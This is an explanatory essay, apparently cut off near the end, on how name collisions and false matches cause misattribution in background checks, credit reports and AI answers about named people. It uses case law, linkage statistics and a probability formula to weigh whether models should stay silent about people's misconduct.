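# Mistaken identity as a reason for AI models to stay silent about named people

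## Namesakes, false matches and the choice to stay silent

People ask AI models whether a doctor has lost a licence, a prospective tenant has an eviction on file, or a job applicant has a conviction. Often the model gets only a name, and many people may share it, so the model can find a true record of wrongdoing and attribute it to an innocent person. One response is for models to say little or nothing about what a named person has done, but whether that is right depends a good deal on how mistaken identity works.

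Suppose a woman asks a model, "Has Dr. John Miller been disciplined?" She means the paediatrician she is taking her son to see next week, who has a clean licence. She has never heard of the surgeon called John Miller whom another state's medical board suspended in 2014 for operating while drunk. The model searches, finds the board's order and answers that Dr. Miller lost his licence for a time in 2014. Checking the answer against the order would not reveal the mistake, because the order is genuine and the model read it correctly. The mistake is in applying the order to the paediatrician.

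Collisions like this are common. John was among the five most common first names in the United States in 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). Miller has been among the fifteen most common surnames in every census with a surname ranking since 1790, as the Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) shows. The number of John Millers is harder to find because the Bureau's files count first and last names separately, not in combination.

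### Terms

A namesake is a different person with the same name, or one close enough to cause confusion. A name collision occurs when one name fits two or more people, so the name alone doesn't show which of them the asker means. A misattribution occurs when a model attributes to one person a fact that is true of another. The paediatrician is the victim of a misattribution caused by a name collision.

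Two more terms come from record linkage, the work of identifying which entries in different files concern the same person. Harron (2022), in *Data linkage in medical research*, distinguishes false matches, which link records of different people, from missed matches, which fail to link records of the same person. Harron, Dibben, Boyd and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, list typing errors, surnames that change on marriage, old addresses and blank fields as the usual causes of missed matches. To avoid both errors, people who link records look for identifiers, which are details such as a date of birth, a town or a licence number that distinguish people with the same name.

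Reticence is a model's practice of saying less than it could, or nothing, about what a named person has done. Asked about a Dr. Miller, a model might refuse to answer, say only that several doctors have that name, or refer the user to the medical board's website. In record linkage terms, a model that refuses every such question avoids false matches but also misses all the true ones.

### Four errors that look alike

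An untrue accusation against the paediatrician could come about in four ways.

- The model picks the wrong namesake: the board suspended the surgeon, and the answer says that it suspended the paediatrician.
- The model merges two people: the answer describes a single Dr. Miller who trained as a surgeon, lost his licence in 2014 and now runs a children's clinic.
- The model gives a person somebody else's role in the same story: the paediatrician testified at a colleague's disciplinary hearing, and the answer makes him the accused.
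- The model fabricates the accusation: no board has ever disciplined any Dr. John Miller, and the answer supplies a suspension anyway, perhaps with a date and a reason.

Only picking the wrong namesake and merging two people are name collisions. When a model confuses the witness, Dr. Miller, with the accused, there is only one Dr. Miller in the story and the model has the right one. Knowing his date of birth would not prevent the error, but reading the report of the hearing more carefully would. The error is still a misattribution, because the charge is true of his colleague.

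Checking a person's identity does not fix a fabricated accusation, because the accusation is true of nobody. If the model established which Dr. Miller the mother meant, down to his licence number, and then made up a suspension, the result would be worse than if it had not checked, because the false claim would clearly be about one man.

All four look the same to the man named, because he sees a false sentence about himself. To tell them apart, someone has to look for the other John Miller, or for the hearing, and often nobody has done this when a case reaches the press. The distinction matters here because a chatbot's false accusation is evidence about mistaken identity only if there was a second person to confuse him with. Developers also need different methods to reduce fabrications than to reduce mix-ups between people, although keeping the model silent would suppress both.

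### What an error rate counts

The error rates of background checks, credit files and language models can seldom be ranked against each other, because they measure different things.

Suppose a service runs 10,000 searches, each on a different doctor, and 50 of the doctors have a disciplinary record. The service finds 40 of those 50, but it also attaches a namesake's record to 60 doctors who have none. It makes a false accusation in 0.6% of searches, but 60 of the 100 records it reports are wrong, so a hospital that receives a report is more likely to have a false one than a true one. Both rates are correct, and the seller will probably quote the one per search. The rate could differ again if it were calculated per person, since several hospitals may search for the same doctor, or per record, since a board may issue several orders against one doctor.

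Harron sets out the standard measures. Precision is the share of reported links that are right, here 40 out of 100. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the system finds, here 40 out of 50. Specificity is the share of non-matches that the system correctly leaves unlinked, here 9,890 out of 9,950, or 99.4%. Because non-matches usually far outnumber matches, specificity is high almost whatever the system does, so Harron concludes that precision and sensitivity are more informative.

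*Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases* describes an attempt to link Brazilian records of stillbirths with records of dengue in pregnancy, between which there were 191 true matches. With a strict threshold, one linkage program returned 125 links, of which 102 were right. With a looser threshold, it returned 788 links, of which 114 were right and 674 were false. The looser threshold added 12 true matches and 651 false ones, and precision fell from about 82% to about 14%.

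In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) looked for people who voted twice in the 2012 US presidential election, using a national file with the name and date of birth attached to each vote. They estimated that about one vote in 4,000 was a double vote, and that clerical errors in marking who had voted might account for many of these. Yet about three million pairs of votes agreed on first name, last name and full date of birth. They estimated that 97% of these pairs were false matches, in which two different people had cast the votes. In a group of states where they could also compare the last four digits of social security numbers, the figure was 99.5%.

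A language model's error rate can likewise be calculated with different denominators. A developer may count errors per question asked. But once the model has told the mother with the appointment that Dr. Miller was suspended, she wants to know how likely it is that this is her Dr. Miller.

### How much a match proves

Forensic statistics has a simple formula for her question. The puzzle behind it is called the island problem, and Slooten and Meester (2012) give the classical version in *Forensic identification*. A crime takes place on an island, and the criminal is known to have some trait. An islander picked at random also has the trait. How likely is it that this islander is the criminal?

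For names, the islanders are the N people who share a name, and the trait is the other identifiers in the record. Assume that the record belongs to one of these N people, and that each was equally likely to be its subject before anyone looked at the identifiers. The person asked about fits the identifiers, and q is the probability that a random namesake would also fit them.

At the start the odds that the record belongs to the person asked about are 1 to N − 1. If the record is his, he fits it for certain. If it is somebody else's, he fits it with probability q. The fit therefore multiplies the odds by 1/q, which makes them 1 to (N − 1)q. Turned back into a probability, this is

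1 / (1 + (N − 1)q).

The formula's denominator is the expected number of people who fit the record. The record's owner certainly fits, and on average (N − 1)q of the other N − 1 people fit by chance. The person asked about is one of the people who fit, and is no more likely than the others to be the record's owner.

If 100 people share a name, all of them fit on the name alone, so q is 1 and the probability that a match is the right person is 1 in 100. Adding the year of birth lowers q to 1/60 if their births are spread evenly over sixty years. The expected number of people who fit is then 2.65, and the probability rises to about 38%. With the full date of birth, q is roughly 1/20,000 (sixty years of days, rounded), and the probability is about 99.5%.

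Many full names have far more than a hundred bearers. In *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly 'find' thousands of duplicate registrations*, Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017) counted 12,553 people named Maria Rodriguez in a file of more than 150 million US voters. That was only the 17th most common full name in the file, and 4,333 full names had at least a thousand bearers. Even in Denmark, a small country, 657 people were called Kirsten Nielsen, the most common full name there, according to The Local's *Why Danes are most likely to be called Anne or Peter* (2021). The largest count is from China, where 252,224 men and 42,058 women were called Zhang Wei, according to official figures in CGTN's *Wang remains the most common surname in China* (2020). Putting these numbers into the formula, with the same two values of q, gives the following results.

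| Name | Bearers | Name alone | With birth year | With full birth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 1% | 38% | 99.5% |
| Kirsten Nielsen | 657 | 0.15% | 8% | 97% |
| Maria Rodriguez | 12,553 | 0.008% | 0.5% | 61% |
| Zhang Wei | 294,282 | 0.0003% | 0.02% | 6% |

No single identifier is enough for every name. A full date of birth is almost enough to identify a particular Kirsten Nielsen, but it barely helps to identify a particular Zhang Wei.

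The assumptions behind these figures are wrong in ways that both overstate and understate the risk of mistaken identity. N should count only the people the record could be about. A medical board disciplines doctors, so N should be the number of doctors called John Miller, which is far smaller than the number of all John Millers. In that respect, the table overstates the risk for questions about doctors.

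Most of the other failures make a match weaker than the formula suggests. Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name tend to be close in age. The U.S. Census Bureau found little overlap between the names popular for babies born in 2020 and those popular in the population as a whole. The Local reports that in Denmark, Anna and Hans are the most common names among people in their nineties, and Camilla and Mathias among people in their twenties. Pettigrew and Komisarchik counted 143 registered voters aged 20 to 79 who went by Mike Pence. If their births had been spread evenly over those sixty years, two or three of them would have been born in the same year as the then vice president, but the voter file had eight. Pettigrew and Komisarchik chose this name to make a point, and one name proves little, but they also found that a voter picked at random had a 36% chance of sharing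 a full name and birth year with at least one other voter. Names are also related to birthdays. Goel and colleagues found that women called June tend to have been born in June, and that many women called Josefina were born on 19 March, the name day.

Relatives can be harder to tell apart than other namesakes, because a father and son may have the same name, live in the same town and even practise the same profession. Slooten and Meester show that, when everyone is equally likely at the start, one can allow for this dependence by replacing (N − 1)q with the sum of the other namesakes' individual probabilities of fitting. Suppose that 98 of the 99 other John Millers each fit the full birth date with probability 1/20,000, and that the last is a son who is certain to fit because a clerk has entered him under his father's date of birth. The expected number of people who fit is now about two, and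 the probability that the match is correct drops from 99.5% to about 50%. Such errors do occur. In seven states, Goel and colleagues found a significant number of pairs of voters with the same name, birth date and address, and suspected that many were fathers and sons with a wrongly recorded date.

Another assumption is that everyone was equally likely to be the match at the start. This is why a name and a full birth date can be nearly conclusive in the formula but almost worthless in the search for double voters. Because hardly anybody votes twice, a person who has already cast one vote is much less likely than any of his namesakes to have cast the other, and a matching birth date does not make up the difference. Similarly, the paediatrician is seeing patients next week, so he is less likely to be the subject of, say, an order permanently revoking a licence than a John Miller we know nothing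 about.

Finally, the record may belong to none of the N people. Its owner may be a Jon Millar whose name a clerk misspelled. The model may also have made the record up, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

### The argument for silence

A model that attaches a record to a person by name alone will usually be wrong when the name is common and the pool is large. A more capable model has the same problem. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark on people in sources from the Mongol world, includes five cases in which two different historical people have exactly the same name. It reports that all five models tested got every one of these cases wrong when given only the names. When also given the source passages, one model told four of the pairs apart and declined to decide the fifth. Five cases are very few, but the result with names alone follows from the set-up, because identical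 names contain nothing that would distinguish the people who have them.

A wrong accusation of misconduct can also do grave harm. The person accused can lose a job or a home and, because the answer appears in a private conversation, may never find out why. Harron advises those linking records to decide whether to avoid false matches or missed ones according to how the links will be used. A system that helps staff give drugs to patients should keep false matches to a minimum, even if it misses some true ones, whereas a system that sends invitations to a screening programme can tolerate writing to some people by mistake. Telling a mother that her son's doctor operated while drunk seems more like the drug case.

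The argument is that a model that has only a name cannot tell who is meant, and accusing the wrong person does serious harm, so models should say nothing about the misconduct of named people. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports a broader position from Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at the European privacy group noyb. In a statement about ChatGPT, she argued that nobody may use a system whose answers are inaccurate or opaque to produce any information about people. The narrower argument, about misconduct, works only if the model has no practical way to get a second identifier, for instance by asking which Dr. Miller the mother means. Silence must also do less harm than the errors it prevents, even counting the harm to the surgeon's own patients, who would get no answer either.

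## Criminal background checks

Screening companies have sold answers to questions like the mother's for decades. An employer hiring a driver or a landlord considering a tenant may pay such a company to look for criminal records under the applicant's name. The company usually has more information than a chatbot given only a doctor's name, because application forms tend to ask for a date of birth and often a social security number. But it still sometimes attaches a stranger's record to the applicant. Court rulings describe how this happens, and two studies measured how often by comparing name-based checks with records that the authorities had linked to fingerprints.

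### How a company makes a report

First Advantage, a large American screening company, had to explain its methods in court after a job applicant sued it. According to the Eleventh Circuit's appeal ruling, *Williams v. First Advantage LNS Screening Solutions Inc* (2020), the company produced 10 to 12 million reports in 2013, at $11 or $12 each.

First Advantage kept a national database of criminal records. When an employer ordered a check, software searched the database for the applicant's details. The company attributed a record to the applicant if the names matched reasonably well and at least one other detail agreed, which could be a birth date, a social security number or a driver's licence number. The court gives the example of Daniel Atreus Kowalski and Dan Kowalski, two Floridians born on the same day. If Dan had a conviction for stealing a car, it could appear in a report on Daniel,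 because the company did not treat a missing middle name as a conflict. A different middle name or initial would have blocked the match.

First Advantage's policy called for a third matching detail, beyond name and birth date, for common names such as Joe Smith. Employees were supposed to look for it in sources such as address histories from the credit bureau Experian, but the company's contract with Experian limited how many of them could run those searches. If an employee found no third detail, a supervisor could approve the report anyway. A match on name and birth date could therefore be enough even for someone named Maria Rodriguez, though it falls well short of proof for a name that common.

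Some companies have required less than that to match a person to a record. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lists several. In 2014 one screening company settled allegations that it had used names alone to tell employers whether applicants were on a sex offender registry. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that RealPage, which screened tenants, required an exact match only on the surname and accepted approximate matches on the first name, middle name and birth date. Some of the databases that screening companies use identify people only by name.

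"People search" websites sell reports to anyone for a fee or a subscription. They do not need the consent of the person searched for and have no common procedure for correcting mistakes, as Accurso notes in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, an article for Criminal Legal News. Accurso adds that the websites have a financial reason to report too much, since their customers are less likely than employers or landlords to face a discrimination suit.

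### Richard Williams and Ricky Williams

Richard Alexander Williams, who sued First Advantage, had lived in Chiefland, Florida, all his life. In February 2012 he applied for a job at the local branch of Rent-A-Center, a rental chain. First Advantage's report on him listed two charges of selling cocaine, both from 2009 in Palm Beach County, against a Ricky Williams. It gave the name and birth date as the grounds for the match, and noted that the first five digits of the social security number in the court files were the same as the applicant's. The charges made him ineligible under Rent-A-Center's criteria. Richard Williams is a common name, but First Advantage had not followed its own procedure for common names.

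Williams disputed the report on 1 March and sent a copy of his driver's licence, which gave his height as five feet ten. First Advantage ordered the paper court files, which listed Ricky Williams as six feet two. On 12 March it sent Rent-A-Center a corrected report, but Rent-A-Center did not renew its job offer.

In 2013 the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie offered Richard Williams a job if he passed a background check. First Advantage again reported Ricky Williams's record as his, and Winn-Dixie did not hire him, according to midpage's summary of *Richard Alexander Williams v. First Advantage* (2020). First Advantage's system could stop a disputed record from reappearing, but it could not record that Richard and Ricky were different men, so any other charge against Ricky could still appear in a report on Richard. A jury awarded Richard $250,000 in compensation and $3.3 million in punitive damages.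 The appeals court upheld the compensation and cut the punitive damages to $1 million.

First Advantage could have told the two men apart without fingerprints by ordering a court file before it sent the first report. It ordered the file only after Williams complained.

Between 2010 and 2013, First Advantage prepared 3,554,163 reports that contained public records and made 13,392 corrections after people successfully objected that a record belonged to somebody else, an error rate of 0.38%. In Florida, the yearly rate varied between 0.28% and 0.64%. In a similar lawsuit, LexisNexis offered evidence that 99.8% of its reports were accurate, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Reverses Punitive Award in FCRA Case*.

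First Advantage sensibly leaves the millions of reports in which it found nothing out of the denominator. But the numerator counts only mistakes that somebody noticed, disputed and got corrected, so 0.38% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. Applicants who have already lost the job may not bother to dispute a mistake, and those who never read the report won't know about it.

### Name checks against fingerprints

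Researchers need a second, more reliable check on the same people to count the mistakes nobody complains about. A national task force arranged such a check in Florida for the US Attorney General. SEARCH, a consortium that works on criminal justice records, gives the results in *Interstate Identification Index Name Check Efficacy* (1999).

The people in the study were applying for jobs and licences for which Florida law required a national criminal record check. Between October 1998 and January 1999, 93,274 of them went through both a name check and a fingerprint search. The name check compared their name, sex, race and date of birth with an FBI index of about 29 million people arrested or indicted for serious offences. Only 3% of the searches included a social security number. The researchers treated the fingerprint result as correct.

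| | Record, by fingerprints | No record, by fingerprints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name check found a possible match | 9,421 | 4,562 | 13,983 |
| Name check found nothing | 1,252 | 78,039 | 79,291 |
| Total | 10,673 | 82,601 | 93,274 |

The name check flagged 5.5% of the people who had no record and missed 11.7% of those who had one. Because people without records far outnumbered those with them, these false matches made up a third of all flags. They were more common among men and people aged 31 to 50. SEARCH attributes this to the index, in which 77% of the entries were men and 58% were people in that age group, so there were more entries these applicants could be wrongly matched to.

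A third may be too low an estimate of the share of flags that were false. Florida had already found 4,859 of the applicants in its own criminal files and confirmed them by fingerprint, so it never sent their prints to the FBI. SEARCH counted them as correct matches because it assumed the national name check would have found them too. SEARCH points out that leaving them out would have skewed the sample. But exactly half of the other 9,124 flags were false.

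The missed matches need a correction in the other direction, because about a third of the 1,252 people whom the name check missed were not in the index. Their records were old and the FBI still kept them on paper, so no matching method could have found them. Others may have hidden on purpose. In a separate analysis that SEARCH describes, the FBI found that 11.7% of job and licence applicants with records had given names different enough from those on file to suggest that they were trying to avoid discovery. (The share of missed matches in Florida is also 11.7%, by coincidence.) An honest applicant with a common name can't give a different name to protect himself from a false match.

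Florida's clerks also reviewed the flags and removed nearly all of the false ones. For each of the 9,124 flags, a clerk at the state's law enforcement department judged whether the person in the index could be the applicant. The clerks rejected 4,751 of the matches. Fingerprints later showed that 4,452 of those applicants had no record, so the clerks had caught all but 110 of the 4,562 false matches. About 2.5% of the 4,373 matches they let stand were false, compared with 50% before the review. They also wrongly rejected 230 correct matches.

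These percentages come from combining two of SEARCH's tallies. The clerks were only deciding which fingerprint cards the FBI should process first, so they may have been more willing to reject a match than someone vetting a childcare worker would be. Still, a person could recognise most of the study's false matches as false from the details already on the screen. The software matched broadly, and a system that passed its results straight to an employer would have produced thousands of accusations that a clerk could have prevented.

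Agencies may skip a second check even when a rule requires it. In the same period, public housing authorities could ask the police for name checks on tenants and applicants, but they had to send in fingerprints whenever a check turned up a possible record. In the 1998 fiscal year the FBI counted 35,372 such hits and received 5,520 sets of fingerprints. Some prints may have arrived after the year ended, but the task force told the Attorney General that the gap strongly suggested that some authorities were ignoring the requirement.

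### Commercial reports against state records

The Florida study tested the FBI's own index. A quarter of a century later, the criminologists Sarah Lageson of Rutgers University and Robert Stewart of the University of Maryland tested two commercial products. Their *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024) covers 101 people in New Jersey who had each faced at least one criminal charge. Legal aid organisations referred them to the study.

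For each person, the researchers obtained three reports. The first was the official state record, which New Jersey links to a person by name and fingerprints. The second came from a regulated screening company of the kind employers use, and the third from an unregulated people-search service. They also interviewed the participants about the reports' contents. They called a charge a false positive if a private report listed it and the state record did not, and a false negative in the reverse case. The counts of individual charges below are from Accurso's article.

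| | Regulated company | People-search service |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| Participants with at least one false negative | 90% | 92% |
| Charges missed, out of 1,323 on state records | 672 (50.8%) | 1,065 (80.5%) |
| Charges reported that were not on state records | 472 | 715 |
| Those charges as a share of all charges reported | 42% | 73.5% |

Accurso gives the 73.5% figure. By the same calculation, 42% of the charges reported by the regulated company, which is the one employers pay, were not on the person's state record. That company also missed half of the charges it should have found. For 24 of the 101 participants, the private sources found no charges.

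Stewart blames the way the companies link records. In the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*, he explains that they match records by name, alias and birth date, while the police use fingerprints, so the companies combine records from different people. One participant had two drug convictions from decades ago. He had once used an alias similar to that of a man with a very long record, and that man's charges appeared under the participant's name for decades.

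This is apparently the same man whose reports Accurso describes. His state record contained two drug charges, from 1986 and 1991. The regulated company added 78 more, including convictions for armed robbery, burglary and arson. If the study counted all 78 as false positives, this one man accounts for about a sixth of the 472. The charge totals therefore reflect a few very bad reports as well as many slightly wrong ones, so the share of participants with at least one error is the better guide to how common mistakes are.

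Even that share doesn't measure how often companies give people a stranger's record, because a charge can be missing from the state record for other reasons. The person may have had it expunged, and Accurso notes that unregulated data companies keep and report expunged charges. The charge may also be a real one from another state, since New Jersey's record covers only New Jersey. A company can also misreport a person's own case. One woman had a minor collision with a police officer's car while she was trying to fill a forged prescription, and prosecutors charged her with attempted murder. A judge dismissed the charges that arose from the collision, but the screening company still listed two counts of attempted murder, and the people-search service listed 20 felony convictions. Both companies had the right woman, so a better identity check would not have prevented these errors.

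More importantly for the paediatrician, everyone in the sample had a record, so the study can't show how often people who have never been charged are matched to someone else's record. That rate could well be lower, since people who have never been arrested seldom have aliases on file for a company to match. The study also covered only one state, New Jersey, and legal aid clients may have more trouble with their records than most people. Other companies may match more carefully than the two the researchers tried.

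One participant had worked for the same firm for almost 30 years when it introduced background checks for existing staff and dismissed him. He found another job and lost that one too, because a report included a conviction for assaulting a police officer in another state. The conviction belonged to a man who shared his name, his birthday and three of the last four digits of his social security number, so comparing all four digits would have told the two men apart.

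### The duty of accuracy

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs background reports used for jobs, housing or credit. A company that compiles them must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person concerned. Because this duty concerns procedures, a wrong report does not by itself break the law. Mistaken identity was one of the reasons for the law. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the first version in 1968, he spoke of people who could not get credit because of something a namesake had done.

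In November 2021 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion concluding that, under this duty, matching records to people by first and last name alone is never a reasonable procedure. It reasoned that information can't be accurate unless it concerns the right person, and that thousands of people may share a name. The remedy is also easy, since the company can use more identifiers or leave the record out. If a source contains only names, the company should look for further details elsewhere before including the record.

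The Bureau refused to promise that any particular set of identifiers would be enough. In 2019 it had settled a case against the screening company Sterling, which it accused of matching records on a name plus either a birth date or an address. It also warned that name-only matching harms some groups more than others. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, while 319 were needed to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. Asian and Black Americans also share surnames more often than white Americans do.

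The Bureau withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced compliance costs, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was never binding. It also said that much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the statutes and gave examples, but the name-only opinion was not among them and appears in the notice only as an item in a list. The Bureau added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". In May 2026 the online library of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, still listed the CFPB's opinion as withdrawn.

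The withdrawal has a limited effect because the duty comes from the statute. When the opinion came out, the Bureau's director said in a statement (CFPB, 2021) that it was not a new interpretation and that courts had repeatedly reached the same conclusion. Courts had done so in two suits against the credit bureau TransUnion, though the Supreme Court later reversed the second, *Ramirez*, on other grounds. The same advocacy group, NCLC (2025), advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The main loss is the prospect that the Bureau itself will enforce its reading.

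Courts have also found fault with companies that matched records on more than a name. David Alan Smith, a delivery driver, had to reapply for his job when his employer changed hands. LexisNexis had his birth date but not his middle name, and it reported a fraud conviction that belonged to David Oscar Smith. According to Justia's summary of *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Sols., Inc* (2016), the error delayed his hiring by six weeks. The appeals court upheld $75,000 in damages because a jury could reasonably find the company negligent for not requiring a middle name. It overturned $150,000 in punitive damages for lack of evidence that LexisNexis had broken the law wilfully.

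The arithmetic supports the jury. The court put the number of David Smiths in the United States at more than 125,000. If a record could belong to any of them and their birth dates are spread over sixty years, about six others will share any given David Smith's birth date. By the island formula, a match on name and birth date has roughly a 14% chance of being right. A company that sells reports on that basis could still have very high accuracy overall, because most of its customers are not called David Smith.

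Screening companies reply that public records often lack the details needed for a careful match. Some courts remove birth dates from published files to protect privacy. Some sex offender registries give only a name and a year of birth, a problem that the law firm Troutman (2020) discusses in an article on another case against First Advantage. The companies have a point, because a match on a name and a year of birth is much weaker than one on a full birth date. Redacting birth dates protects the people in the files, but it takes away their namesakes' easiest way of proving that they are somebody else.

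But missing birth dates explain only some of the errors. In both the Williams and Smith cases, the company had a birth date that matched. Checking height in one case and a middle name in the other would have prevented the mistake. When a record contains only a name, the company does not have to attribute it to anyone.

In the case that Troutman discusses, First Advantage reported that a registered sex offender in Pennsylvania had the same first and last name as the applicant, a man called Erickson. The Eleventh Circuit held that a report breaks the accuracy rule only if it is factually wrong or objectively likely to mislead its reader, according to Justia's summary of *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services Corp* (2020). The two men did share a name, so First Advantage's statement was true, and the court found no violation. The Bureau was stricter the following year and told companies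 to find more identifiers before including such a record. A warning that a namesake has a record is accurate, but it leaves the employer to work out whether the applicant is the offender, and an employer with other candidates may hire one of them instead.

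## Credit reports and terrorist-list alerts

Unlike a screening company, which matches records to a person when a customer orders a report, a credit bureau keeps a standing file on each borrower and adds records to it every month. If it puts a stranger's debt in someone's file, lenders will keep seeing that debt until somebody notices the mistake. Bureaus compare several identifiers before they add a debt. But TransUnion, one of the bureaus, also sold lenders a warning that an applicant might be on a government list of terrorists and other barred people, and for years it based that warning on names alone.

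### How two people's debts end up in one file

Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, dominate credit reporting in the United States. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), each held files on more than 200 million adults. In a typical month each received updates on over 1.3 billion accounts from about 10,000 lenders, debt collectors and other companies. An update comes with the details the borrower gave when applying for the loan, which may include a name, address, phone number, birth date and social security number, though some are often missing. An algorithm compares these details with the bureau's files and assigns the account to the person who matches best, even if the match is imperfect.

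The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) explains why social security numbers often fail to show whose account is whose, even though no two people should have the same number. Some lenders never ask for the number, some applicants misremember it, and clerks misread or mistype it. The credit bureaus therefore accept an account whose number differs from the one on file if the other details match well enough.

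Requiring every detail to match exactly would cause missed matches instead. A woman may apply for one loan as Elizabeth and the next as Betty, then marry and move house. A strict bureau would split her debts among several files, and a lender who saw only one of them might lend her more than she could repay. Her report might also omit an account she had always paid on time, which could lower her credit score.

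Lenient matching can put two people's records in one file, which the credit industry calls a mixed file. Suppose a father and son share a name and an address, and the son takes out a car loan from a lender that doesn't report his birth date. The loan matches the father's file almost perfectly, so the bureau may put it there. Unrelated people's records can also be mixed if they have similar names and a clerk's error makes one social security number look like the other. Bureaus also combine separate files when a new address or phone number suggests that they belong to one person, so a single wrong detail could merge two credit histories.

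If the son then stops paying, his father's score falls. The unpaid loan is missing from the son's own file, so his score may be higher than it should be, and he has little reason to report the mistake.

### The Federal Trade Commission's accuracy study

Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to find out how accurate credit reports were, and it published the main results in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). The agency's contractors mailed invitations to randomly chosen people with credit histories, and adjusted recruitment so that participants' credit scores would resemble the public's. The 1,001 participants reviewed 2,968 reports.

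A study associate went through the reports with each participant and looked for errors that could affect a credit score. Participants then disputed these errors through the ordinary legal process. The company behind the FICO credit score calculated what each score would be if the participant was right about every error. After the bureaus responded, the researchers obtained new reports and recalculated the scores where the bureaus had accepted only some of the changes. They left the rest of each file unchanged so that a new loan or late payment in the meantime would not affect the comparison.

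| Outcome | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 21% |
| Bureaus changed every disputed item | 97 | 9.7% |
| Credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Score rose into a better category for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

The last row is the best guide to how many people were paying more to borrow because of an error. In May 2012 the interest rate on a five-year car loan could be as low as 3.7% for borrowers in the top category and as high as 17.3% for those near the bottom. Most corrections mattered much less. For more than half of the people whose scores changed, the largest change was under 20 points.

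Only 3.9% of those invited took part, and people who suspect an error may be keener to have their reports checked. The Commission compared participants with people who hadn't responded, found them similar in most respects and expected any bias to be modest. The study also missed most errors in people's favour, because participants mainly disputed entries that hurt them. If a bureau moves a bad debt from one person's file to another's, this method can detect the harm to the second person but will usually miss the benefit to the first.

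Howard Shelanski, who directed the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, called the results "eye-opening numbers for American consumers". The research group PERC (2017) cited the same results, along with its own, as evidence that reports were more accurate than people had believed. In its study of 3,876 reports, about 19% contained a possible error, compared with 24% in the Commission's study, counted the same way. PERC's participants had no study associate to help them, which may account for some of the difference. The Commission and PERC disagree mostly about what to compare the numbers with. The Commission noted that more scores had changed than earlier industry estimates had suggested.

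Neither headline figure is a rate of mistaken identity, because a payment wrongly reported as late counts as an error, and so does a debt listed twice. The Federal Trade Commission recorded when participants disputed an item as "not mine" and treated this as possible evidence of a merged file. Such disputes were especially common for debts in collection. Excluding cases with no known outcome, participants disputed 502 of these debts and said that 413 were not theirs. The bureaus changed 50.6% of the 413.

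The 413 debts appeared on 190 reports, and the bureaus changed 61.1% of those reports in response. That is about 116 reports, or 3.9% of all those in the study. The rate of merged files could be lower or higher than this. It could be lower because identity thieves may have opened some of the accounts in participants' names, and some participants may not have recognised their own debts, perhaps because a lender had sold the debt to a collector with an unfamiliar name. Bureaus also delete an account when the lender or collector can't confirm that it exists, so a deletion doesn't prove that the debt was somebody else's. The rate could be higher because the 3.9% leaves out ordinary loans and credit cards, which can also end up in the wrong file.

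### What complaints can and cannot measure

Complaint counts cover far more people than any study could recruit. In 2011 the bureaus received about 8 million communications from people disputing something in their files, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Because one person can dispute several items, these led to between 32 and 38 million investigations. In 2007 there were between 47 and 53 million disputed items. The files had not necessarily become more accurate by 2011, since more people were applying for credit in 2007, especially for mortgages, and so had more reason to look at their reports.

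Disputes, like First Advantage's corrections, cover only the errors that people notice. In 2010 and 2011, at most 44 million consumers a year got a copy of their file, though each bureau had files on more than 200 million. Between 1.3% and 3.9% of active borrowers disputed something in 2011. When the Federal Trade Commission's researchers went through people's reports with them, 26% disputed something.

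Some people also give up. For its 2015 report, the Federal Trade Commission interviewed 121 participants whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. By then, 37 of them accepted that the original entry was correct, so a count of complaints includes some people who had no error. The other 84 still believed something was wrong, but half of them planned no further action, most often because the mistake seemed unimportant or they had lost interest.

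Merged files may be particularly hard to correct by complaining. In 2012 the bureaus sent about 85% of disputes over accounts to the company that reported the account, usually as one or two numeric codes. They added an explanation in only 26% of cases and generally didn't forward the borrower's documents. If the father says the car loan isn't his, the lender can truthfully reply that a man of that name at that address owes the money. The lender's records are right, but the bureau put the loan in the wrong man's file.

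### A warning based on two names

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, or OFAC, keeps a list of people with whom Americans may not do business, including terrorists and drug traffickers. Companies that deal with them risk heavy fines. In 2002 TransUnion began selling lenders a product called OFAC Advisor, which put an alert on a credit report if the applicant seemed to be on the list. In *Ramirez v. TransUnion* (2020), Murguia and McKeown, two federal appeals judges who disagreed about parts of the case, describe how the product worked.

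TransUnion used software from another company, Accuity, which compared the applicant's first and last names with those on the list. Similar names counted as matches, so a Cortez could match a Cortes. The software did not check birth dates. For tax liens and bankruptcy judgments, TransUnion required at least one identifier besides the name. It did not require one for the sanctions list because it believed, wrongly, that the legal duty of accuracy did not cover information stored in Accuity's database.

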